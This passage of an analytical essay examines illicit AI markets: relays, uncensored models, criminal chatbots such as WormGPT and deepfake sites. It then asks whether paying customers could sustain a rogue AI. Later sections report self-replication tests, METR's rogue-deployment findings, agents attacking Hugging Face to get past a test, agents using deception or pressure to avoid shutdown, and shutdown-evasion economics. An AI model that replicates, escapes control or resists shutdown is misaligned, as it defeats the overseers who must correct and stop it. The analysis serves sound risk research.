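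The figures so far do not show that existing measures have reduced the trade. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had strengthened its detection and account checks. It later attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. According to 안, Anthropic's count for May to July was 151 million, or about 1.6 million a day. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and the figures cover one company's distillation, not relay sales, but they are hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect.

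The Chinese government could threaten resellers with punishment much more credibly than the American government could. It has mostly tolerated the use of American models. In September 2026, however, its internet regulator questioned the seven companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic had reported that both secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude, including material from Chinese police systems. The regulator apparently objected to sensitive data leaving the country. Relays also send their customers' data abroad, so the same concern could eventually lead China to act against them, even if it still welcomes access to American models.

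## Testing the theory on AI sold for crime and uncensored use

A relay needs accounts that a developer can close, but someone who sells uncensored AI can avoid this by using an open-weight model. However, the seller's customers can also download a free model themselves and stop paying.

### What buyers want and what the law bans

Only some buyers of uncensored AI want anything illegal. Those who want help with fraud or hacking usually do, since fraud and breaking into other people's computers are crimes in the United States, Britain and most other countries. Others want sexual or violent fiction, which is generally lawful in the United States and Britain if the characters are imaginary adults. But some countries ban pornography altogether, and sexual material about children can be a crime even when it is fictional.

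Laws increasingly ban sexual images of real people who have not consented. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 48 American states had laws on the abuse of intimate images by 2023. In May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI, and required platforms to remove them on request. Britain's Online Safety Act makes websites assess and reduce the risk that their users will see illegal content.

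Many people simply dislike refusals. A novelist may want to write a convincing murderer, or a security tester may want to attack their own server. They usually break no law by running an uncensored text model, so the obstacle for them, as for many relay customers, is a company's policy rather than a legal ban.

### The declared uses of 11,598 models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They trained a program to judge whether each model was uncensored from its description and the models and data its maker had used. The program labelled 11,598 of them uncensored. When they tested a sample, the 84 uncensored models answered 69 percent of harmful requests, and the 22 ordinary models answered 23 percent.

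The total makes the supply look more varied than it is. About three quarters of the models are copies of others, compressed to run on cheaper hardware. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral AI released without moderation. Many people who downloaded it probably had no interest in forbidden content.

The researchers sorted the models by the uses their makers declared, and a model could have several:

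| Declared use | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored content in general | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Hacking and security testing | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

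Lin and colleagues call all ten uses malicious, but few of them clearly are. Erotic stories about adults are mostly lawful, and companies pay people to hack their systems and report the weaknesses. At most 1,220 models, about a tenth, declare a use connected with coding or hacking. Criminals can also use the general-purpose models. The labels describe what the makers advertised, not how people used the models.

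Paid services show a similar pattern. The researchers confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 70 percent charged users, by subscription or through credits. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged $20 to $100 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts whose users said they had paid, which is a minimum count of paying customers. Subscribers also got voice calls with the characters, so they were paying for more than a model they could have downloaded free. The site banned role-play involving child abuse, but some users kept finding ways around the ban, so lawful and unlawful demand can support the same business.

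### Criminal AI services in 2023

Several of the same researchers had already studied AI services sold specifically for crime. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023. They found 25 advertisements for 14 services. The number of advertisements rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023. They also found 198 chatbots on two public platforms that would produce malicious code, scam websites or phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

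Eight of the 14 services charged monthly fees of about $65 to $199. By comparison, one ready-made piece of malicious software cost $399. The researchers got two services free and paid for seven. Three other sellers took their money and never gave them access.

The nine services tested were mostly poor. When asked for malicious code, they produced a program that compiled between 5 and 67 percent of the time. Compiling turns code into a form a computer can run. Of the 50 programs the services wrote to exploit two known security flaws, only 22 compiled and none worked. In a survey, 83 people recognised 78 percent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of those written before such AI existed. As with relays, price did not indicate quality.

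By March 2024 only four of the nine criminal services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, which it could do without finding the sellers. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so anyone counting advertisements would have overestimated the supply.

Current models write much better code than those of 2023, so this study's test results are weak evidence of what a criminal could get from AI today.

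### The closure of WormGPT and the reuse of its name

WormGPT was the first criminal chatbot to sell widely. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 200 customers had paid for it. Licences cost €500 to €5,000. He admitted that it differed from other uncensored AI only in having what he called a large dataset.

Its known revenue was modest. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth a total of $28,325, to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. If 200 customers had each bought a €500 licence, the maker would have received €100,000. He may have had other addresses or earlier sales, or he may have exaggerated the number of customers. Some customers may also have paid the monthly price of €109 listed in the study, which would have brought in less.

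Publicity ended the business. According to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, more than 100 news sites had covered it. CISO2CISO reports that the seller closed it on about 9 August, a day after Krebs published the interview, and complained of too much public attention. Another seller had withdrawn four rival chatbots six days earlier. As on Silk Road 2.0, fear of exposure seems to have made sellers quit even though nobody had arrested them.

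The service may not have stopped at once. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* reports that the customers' login page was still running after the announcement, and the last payment that Lin and colleagues traced came a month later. WormGPT was also one of the three services that took the researchers' money and gave them nothing. Other buyers complained too, and ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a reviewer who called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT".

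The name WormGPT outlasted the original product, and by 2025 many of the uncensored chatbots on criminal forums were using it, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. They typically cost €60 to €100 a month. The security company Cato Networks examined two of them. One relied on Grok, which runs on the servers of its developer, xAI, so xAI could in principle cut off the seller. The other used a model from Mistral AI that anyone can download, and Mistral AI could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

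Some of this was renewed supply, since Cato Networks found capable models behind both products, but it came from new sellers. The Record reports no connection between them and the original maker, whereas many seized attack-for-hire services came back under the same operators. The new sellers used a name that the press had made famous and that its owner could not defend in court. That fame would also help a seller who had no product. Nobody has measured how many of the later offers were frauds, but three of the ten services that Lin and colleagues paid for in 2023 delivered nothing.

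### Criminal forums by 2026

The best evidence on the current market comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas's *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). They used AI-related search terms to collect 175,290 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to July 2026. They then sorted the threads by topic with software and read several thousand themselves.

Hughes and colleagues found that interest in criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024. Most of the people who discussed these products were asking for free access, speculating about the future or complaining that the code didn't work. They saw no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used the chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. The self-described developers of one well-known chatbot, which had left the market, told a forum that anyone could get the same results from the free model they had used.

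Criminals turned to mainstream AI instead. From January 2026, many forum users adopted Claude, mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful. Scams by people who pretended to resell access to Claude also became more common on the forums.

Developers' safeguards seem to have made crime harder. After late 2024, forum users struggled to find ways around them, and those they found usually worked for a week or less. Some users switched to running open-weight models on their own computers, but these were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results. The safeguards did less to block help with general programming, because a request for help with a website looks the same whoever makes it.

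*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark-web fraud forum, also found little sign of AI in the later stages of crime. Forum members mentioned AI mainly when discussing tools and techniques. In discussions of carrying out a fraud or extracting the money, the researchers counted only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events.

Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a claim by an executive at the security company Halcyon that AI crime tools are surging on the dark web. New products keep appearing. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service found by the security company Sophos. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026) describes another that costs eight dollars a month, about an eighth of the lowest monthly price in the 2023 sample.

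Both accounts can be right, because sellers can post many advertisements and still find few customers. But security companies profit from alarm about the threats they protect against. One cheap product also doesn't prove that prices have fallen generally. Forum studies, in turn, miss private groups and skilled criminals who keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools were transforming crime, people would be selling add-ons and guides on the forums, where the researchers found almost none.

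### The shutdown of a site for sexual images

Websites that share sexual images of real people provide a better-measured example of what happens after a closure. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known of these sites, shut down after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

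They used a method called a synthetic control. For each section with AI-made or faked images, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site so that the mixture matched its activity before the law passed. The mixture's later activity then gave an estimate of what would have happened without the law or the shutdown. The table shows how far actual posting differed from that estimate:

| Section | Difference in posts per week |
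|---|---|
| Website A, AI images and fakes | +737 |
| Website B, AI-generated images | +103 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 |
| Request board on an anonymous forum | +3,294 |

The differences for fakes and celebrities on Website B were small enough to be due to chance. On the request board, people asked strangers to make or find images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86 percent asked for sexual images of real people, usually private individuals such as classmates, coworkers or girlfriends. The AI section of Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and the AI section of Website B gained 11 more.

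Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved to other sites. Some of it probably did, but the increase looks too large for that to explain all of it. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that. Posts on different sites are not equivalent, and MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but something else was probably increasing activity too.

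Better image-making tools are an obvious possible cause of the growth. The synthetic control could not account for them, because improvements in AI would not have made ordinary pornographic sections grow. The timing is also a problem, because activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or were reacting to a British enforcement deadline that month. The AI section of Website B may also include pictures of people who don't exist.

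The study is stronger evidence that the law and the shutdown failed to suppress activity on these sites. It measured posts and contributors, so it doesn't show how many people viewed the images. It also doesn't test strict enforcement, because the researchers saw no sign that the three sites were removing anything. MrDeepfakes was mainly a place to share images and get advice, so the tools for making them stayed in use after it closed.

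Those tools may be vulnerable in how they reach customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists the technologies that help people find them, including search engines, app stores and advertising platforms, and reports that advertisements send them large numbers of visitors. A few big companies control these channels. If these companies refused the advertisements, committed users would still find the tools, but the makers would lose customers who don't already know where to look, much as attack-for-hire services did when search engines removed them.

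### How free models limit sellers' profits

A free substitute limits what a criminal seller can charge. Suppose a customer would need three hours to set up an open-weight model, values his time at $20 an hour and would spend $10 a month on computing. Over six months, the free model would cost him $120, or $20 a month. If it works as well as the criminal service, he won't pay more than that for the service. Someone who would need ten hours would pay up to about $43 a month.

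This changes how enforcement affects revenue. Suppose 1,000 people pay $15 a month, and police pressure then forces sellers to charge $25. If 600 customers can set up their own model for $20 a month and leave, sellers' revenue falls from $15,000 to $10,000. Those 600 still use uncensored AI, so the crackdown reduces sellers' income without reducing use. With cocaine, a price rise often leaves revenue unchanged or increases it, because users have no such alternative.

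There are signs of this competition on underground forums. Lin and colleagues (2025) found 32 listings about uncensored models on three forums, and in 12 of these, experienced users explained how to build free alternatives to the paid criminal products. Such advice takes customers away from sellers, who then have less money to improve or advertise their products. It also makes fraud harder, since people who run their own model don't have to trust a stranger with their money.

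Yet the same free models leave the police with little to shut down. Even if Hugging Face removed all 11,598 models, 3,826 of them would still be available on at least one of five other sites, and the copies on people's own computers would remain. The people who uploaded them may have broken no law. Running a model at home also avoids creating the records that a mainstream chatbot company can check and the police can request. Free supply removes the effort of finding a seller and the risk of fraud, both of which discourage buyers in ordinary illegal markets.

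Which effect matters more depends on how good the free models are and what people use them for. For fraud and hacking, the evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that free models have hurt sellers without giving unskilled criminals much new ability. That may change as better open-weight models are released, because criminals can keep using them for free and developers can't withdraw them the way OpenAI withdrew a model that ran on its own servers.

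Free AI tools for making sexual images have already done serious harm. Hughes and colleagues found a seller in 2023 who charged $1 for a fake nude picture, or $75 for 90. In early 2026, users of Grok's image generator, which had few restrictions on sexual content, made sexualised images of real people without their consent. A mainstream tool can put sellers who charge by the picture out of business while greatly increasing the number of victims. Policies on such images should be judged by the number of victims, because sellers' income could fall to zero while the abuse grows.

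Much of the remaining demand could move to lawful services. If mainstream developers let adults write sexual or violent fiction, uncensored services would lose many of their customers, as illegal cannabis sellers did in Canada after legalization. People who want to defraud or humiliate someone would still need a seller or a free model, so the change would do little to protect their victims directly. But it would reduce the revenue of sites that serve both groups and leave investigators fewer harmless users to sort through.

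## Judging whether paying customers could sustain rogue AI

People run the documented relays, criminal chatbots and image-sharing sites. They open the accounts, collect the money and decide when to quit. A rogue AI would have nobody in charge, and no one has documented one that covers its costs by selling services.

The nearest exceptions come from cryptocurrency. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes an experiment, launched in 2024, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hold their own digital wallets, create tokens to raise money for their running costs, and launch successor agents. Some survived and others died out. The hardware they use can hide an agent's keys even from the person who launched it. But people who buy such tokens are presumably betting on the price, so they are closer to gamblers than to customers for a service. *Giving AI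 Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) recounts the better-known case of an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a joke token and promoted the token until its value passed $1 million.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that operators can still shut down the servers an agent runs on, even if the agent has a wallet. Agents may also be less autonomous than the sellers of AI-agent tokens suggest. IC3, an academic research group, studied more than 1,900 projects, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*. Most AI-agent platforms showed no clear evidence of autonomous trading, although their tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion.

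In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without permission over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, which also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents were trying to get past a hacking test, and they had no customers. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, cites the attack as a real case of AI breaking in and breaking out, but treats full escape as hypothetical. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise reports no confirmed case, outside controlled research, of an AI avoiding shutdown or copying itself to another machine.

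### Four conditions that must hold together

For customers to keep a rogue AI running:

- A rogue AI has to exist.
- It has to sell something that buyers can't get more safely elsewhere.
- It has to be able to receive money and spend it.
- It has to obtain computing power faster than others shut it down.

An AI could become rogue without escaping from anyone. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe agents that a developer launches for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and that keep going after the developer loses interest or disappears. They write two of the conditions as inequalities:

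- E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is its running cost, including AI usage, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts
- λ(start) > λ(takedown), where the first is the rate at which new copies start and the second is the rate at which others shut copies down

An agent that meets the first inequality can still fail. If its only copy runs on one rented server, the hosting company can shut it down by closing the account, however much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues call self-supporting agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

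METR named this threat "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Some argue that even AI systems of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate, because small groups of copies could hide in many places, as insurgents do. Others reply that such systems would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies and would soon fall behind them, unless the companies slowed down.

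These positions are compatible, because a rogue AI might survive for years as a nuisance without ever becoming powerful. In a market, survival matters more than power, since a small seller that is hard to remove can still serve its customers.

AI developers have given replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards until 2026, when the company removed it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. Air and colleagues report both changes, which are better evidence of how the companies rank risks than of what their models can do.

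### Tests of copying and escape

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's files, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access while evading human control. Its *RepliBench* tests parts of each ability with 20 families of tasks. The best of seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest versions.

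The scores make the models look more dependable than they were because they measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts would score 52 percent. Unlike in a test, a failed attempt in the real world could cost money or alert somebody.

The models handled cryptocurrency payments and the websites of computing providers well, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they never passed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. UK AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially as image generators improved.

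Those tests looked at each ability separately. Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, tested in 2026 whether a model could break into another computer and install a working copy of an AI there, all in one run. Success rates rose steeply between generations of models:

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
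| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own files. Qwen models could copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33 percent of runs. In one demonstration, a Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

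The researchers made the target computers easy to break into, giving each a known type of flaw and no other defences, and they told the models to attack. The experiment therefore shows that models can do the copying, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could do it against a company that is watching its network. The copies also didn't have to earn anything.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They had two studies on it, with conflicting results. Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before the steep rise shown in the table.

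Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected that how robust they could plausibly make one would increase much further within months.

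METR relied on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and each could remove non-public information about itself. Still, the conclusion isn't flattering to the companies, so it seems unlikely that their influence produced it.

A rogue deployment inside a company would use the company's own computers, so it would need no customers while it stayed hidden. It would need another source of computing power only after it left or the company discovered it.

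### The price a rogue AI would need

Police can't jail an AI, so a rogue seller may not need the extra pay that human sellers demand for the risk of prison. In the earlier example of Becker and colleagues' price formula, it costs $30 to produce and hide each unit, and police capture one unit in five. The table applies that formula to three kinds of seller. The first column of prices assumes a punishment as bad as losing $100 on each captured unit, and the second doubles it:

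| Seller | Punishment of $100 | Punishment of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $62.50 | $87.50 |
| Rogue AI without human helpers | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Rogue AI whose helpers face half the punishment | $50.00 | $62.50 |

Harsher sentences would therefore not directly affect the price that a fully independent AI needs, but they would raise the price that its human competitors need. The AI could then undercut them by more, or charge the same as they do and make a larger profit. A government that relied on long sentences to suppress a trade could thus give an advantage to an AI it couldn't sentence.

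That $37.50 covers replacing captured goods but not other losses. If investigators also seized $20 of the AI's money for each captured unit, the price would have to rise by $5. An AI that put avoiding shutdown above almost everything else would also spend more on hiding. In controlled tests, some agents have used deception or pressure to keep running.

A rogue AI's human helpers could still go to prison. The AI may need somebody to pass an identity check, receive money or plug in a machine, and that person will want to be paid for the risk. Qu and colleagues expect that the first self-funding agents will probably share their income with their developers, because this gives developers a reason to build them. Such an agent would not yet be rogue. Police could arrest its developer, and if all the agent's money were in a shared wallet, the developer could stop the agent by emptying it.

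The size of the AI's advantage depends on what it sells. In 1990, about a quarter of the retail price of cocaine compensated sellers for the risk of prison. Relay operators usually risk only their accounts, so an AI that ran a relay would save almost nothing by being immune to prison. An AI would gain most in trades such as hacking for hire, where human sellers do go to prison.

### How many customers it would take

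Suppose a rogue AI spends $2,000 a month on computing and other running costs. Each time somebody shuts it down, it spends $1,500 to start again elsewhere, and each customer brings in $50 a month after the cost of serving him. All of these figures are invented. The number of customers it needs is:

(2,000 + 1,500 × shutdowns per month) ÷ 50

| Shutdowns a month | Monthly costs | Customers needed | New customers needed each month |
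|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,500 | 70 | 47 |
| 2 | $5,000 | 100 | 133 |
| 4 | $8,000 | 160 | 427 |

The last column assumes that half the customers leave after each shutdown, that nobody leaves otherwise, and that new customers arrive at a steady rate. Going from two shutdowns to four raises the number of customers needed by 60 percent, but more than triples the number of new customers the AI has to find each month. The share who leave may be higher than half, since the attack-for-hire websites that police seized in December 2022 lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors.

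A successful criminal seller could reach these numbers. Known payments for the WormGPT chatbot averaged roughly $15,000 a month, which would cover the costs in every row. But WormGPT got more free publicity than most sellers do. A seller that needs hundreds of new customers a month has to advertise, and advertising makes the seller easier for police to find.

Copying could make it unusually fast to replace a rogue AI. New bootleggers took a year or two to learn their trade after 1920, whereas a copy of an AI starts with everything the original knew and might also have its customer list and access to its money. An AI could store copies of its files in several places at little cost and start one only when another shut down.

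Running many copies at once costs more because each needs computing power. If five copies each cost $2,000 a month and each faces two shutdowns, the total is $25,000 and the AI needs 500 customers. Copying increases supply without increasing demand, so the copies would compete for the same buyers. They may also share weaknesses, so a method for finding one could find the rest.

The cost of restarting matters as much as the speed. In the example, an AI with 100 customers and two shutdowns a month just breaks even. After a third shutdown, it might start a new copy within minutes, but it would have no income left to pay for it. Investigators could therefore try to raise the $1,500 restart cost, for instance by making it harder to open new accounts, as well as shutting the AI down more often.

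### Cheaper computing

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate from five tests of mathematics, science and games that the cost for AI to reach a given score has been falling 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the decline at about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, which is about the same rate.

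Suppose $1,600 of the rogue AI's $2,000 in running costs is for AI computing, and this part falls 13-fold in a year, to $123. Running costs then drop to $523. The table assumes that the cost of restarting stays at $1,500, because it consists mainly of new accounts, identities and human help:

| | Now | A year later, customers still bring in $50 | A year later, customers bring in $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
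| Running costs | $2,000 | $523 | $523 |
| Customers needed with two shutdowns a month | 100 | 71 | 141 |
| Customers needed with four shutdowns a month | 160 | 131 | 261 |

If computing gets cheaper and competition doesn't lower the price the AI can charge, it needs fewer customers. But its competitors' computing also gets cheaper, so the price would probably fall. If the price halved, the AI would need more customers than before, even though its own costs had dropped. Lawful companies don't pay for restarts, so a larger share of their costs falls when computing gets cheaper.

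The result could go the other way if cheaper computing made restarts cheaper too, or if it let a capable AI run on a few ordinary machines that attract no attention. A rogue AI might also get less than the 13-fold saving. The price of computing has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI performance, which suggests that better models account for much of the fall. An AI that kept running the same model would benefit from cheaper hardware but miss the savings from newer models, and customers might want newer models anyway.

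### Competition for buyers

A rogue AI that sold ordinary work, such as programming or illustration, would compete with lawful AI companies that have similar abilities, lower costs and a reason to keep customers satisfied. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved a lot since that 2025 result, but these include lawful agents that customers can rent directly.

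An agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer of another system puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. At that rate, the blogging agent would have made a profit of about $32. This is weak evidence for a viable business, since it rests on one report of a single week, and the money came through a commercial platform that could have closed the account.

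A rogue AI might pose as a human freelancer, and customers could then buy from it without knowing it was rogue. It would still compete with people who use lawful AI to do the same work. Any buyer who asked for a video call, a tax number or a signed contract could cause trouble for it.

Illegal services look more promising, because lawful companies refuse to sell them. But human criminals already sell them, and they can use mainstream AI or free open-weight models to help. To win these buyers, a rogue AI would have to offer something that neither human sellers nor free models provide as cheaply. The most plausible candidate is work that is too dangerous for human sellers, because the AI's price wouldn't include compensation for the risk of prison.

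### Trust in a seller nobody can punish

A cheated customer can't sue a rogue AI, and the AI has no employer or licence to lose. As with relays, buyers who can't tell an honest AI from a fraudulent one will pay less for both. A rogue AI with a good reputation would also attract impostors using its name, as WormGPT did.

This objection is weaker for crime than for lawful work. People who hire a human criminal can't sue him either, and they rely on reviews or on a third party that holds the money until the job is done. An AI could use the same arrangements. If it expected to stay in business longer than a human who plans to retire, it might protect its reputation more carefully.

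Customers who order a crime also have to worry about the evidence they give the seller. Police may obtain it when they seize a server, as they did from attack-for-hire services. A rogue AI that was shut down every two weeks would expose its customers to this risk each time, unless it kept few records.

### Hardware and payments as bottlenecks

Some agents consist of instructions and stored memories, and send each request to a company's model. A rogue agent that works this way depends on the company as a relay does, and the few developers with capable enough models could cut it off once they recognised it. A rogue AI that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't depend on a developer in this way. In early 2026 some researchers were reassured that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, but that reassurance will no longer hold once these models are good enough for whatever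 the rogue AI sells.

A rogue AI needs hardware. A few companies design and make most advanced AI chips, so the supply of new ones could be a bottleneck. But many suitable chips are already in use around the world, including in gaming computers, and some companies rent them out with few checks on who is renting them. Cutting off all these sources would be extremely difficult. Even people who expect rogue AI to be hard to stop agree that governments could probably keep it from obtaining a large share of the world's chips.

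The bottleneck would therefore limit how large rogue AI operations grow more than whether they survive. An operation that rents thousands of chips uses a lot of electricity, pays large bills and gives investigators many places to look, but one that serves 160 customers might need only a handful of machines. A government could keep rogue AI operations small and still face many small sellers.

Payments may be a stronger constraint, though probably a temporary one. An AI has no legal identity, and the models in UK AISI's tests could not fake one, so it can't easily open a bank account. Cryptocurrency avoids this problem because whoever has the key controls the money. Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of AI usage and cloud computing already accept it. If enough of them do, a rogue AI could earn and spend money without a bank.

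Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, however, and investigators have used it to trace the income of both relays and criminal chatbots. Companies that sell computing power could check whether a customer's money comes from a known criminal wallet. This would work best if most large sellers did it, since a rogue AI could move its business to those that didn't. Identity checks on people who rent powerful chips would have the same weakness, and would add expense and reduce privacy for honest customers.

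### Money without willing customers

A rogue AI may not need customers. It could steal computing power, as the models in Palisade Research's experiment did on test machines, or defraud people. If theft and fraud met all its needs, lowering demand for its services would not affect it.

Victims are a less dependable source of income than buyers because they want the AI gone. The owner of a hijacked server will eventually notice the bill or the slow performance, whereas a satisfied customer has no reason to report anything. In the example, running on stolen machines would save the AI $2,000 a month. But if the owners' complaints raised the number of shutdowns from two to four, restarts would cost $6,000, and the AI would need 120 customers instead of 100. Theft would save money only if stolen machines were cheap to replace, as they might be for an AI that could break into new ones faster than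 owners repaired them.

The two kinds of income could also support each other. A rogue AI might start by running on stolen computers and use them to build a paying business, or it might sell the data it stole. In the second case demand would matter, as it does for burglars, who need people to buy what they steal.

Preventing rogue AI from supporting itself would therefore require reducing both its income from customers and its income from theft. Customers respond to warnings, lawful alternatives and the risk of exposure, but these don't protect a poorly secured server. Better computer security and fraud prevention would reduce the stolen income, and they are worth having even if no rogue AI ever appears, because human criminals exploit the same weaknesses.
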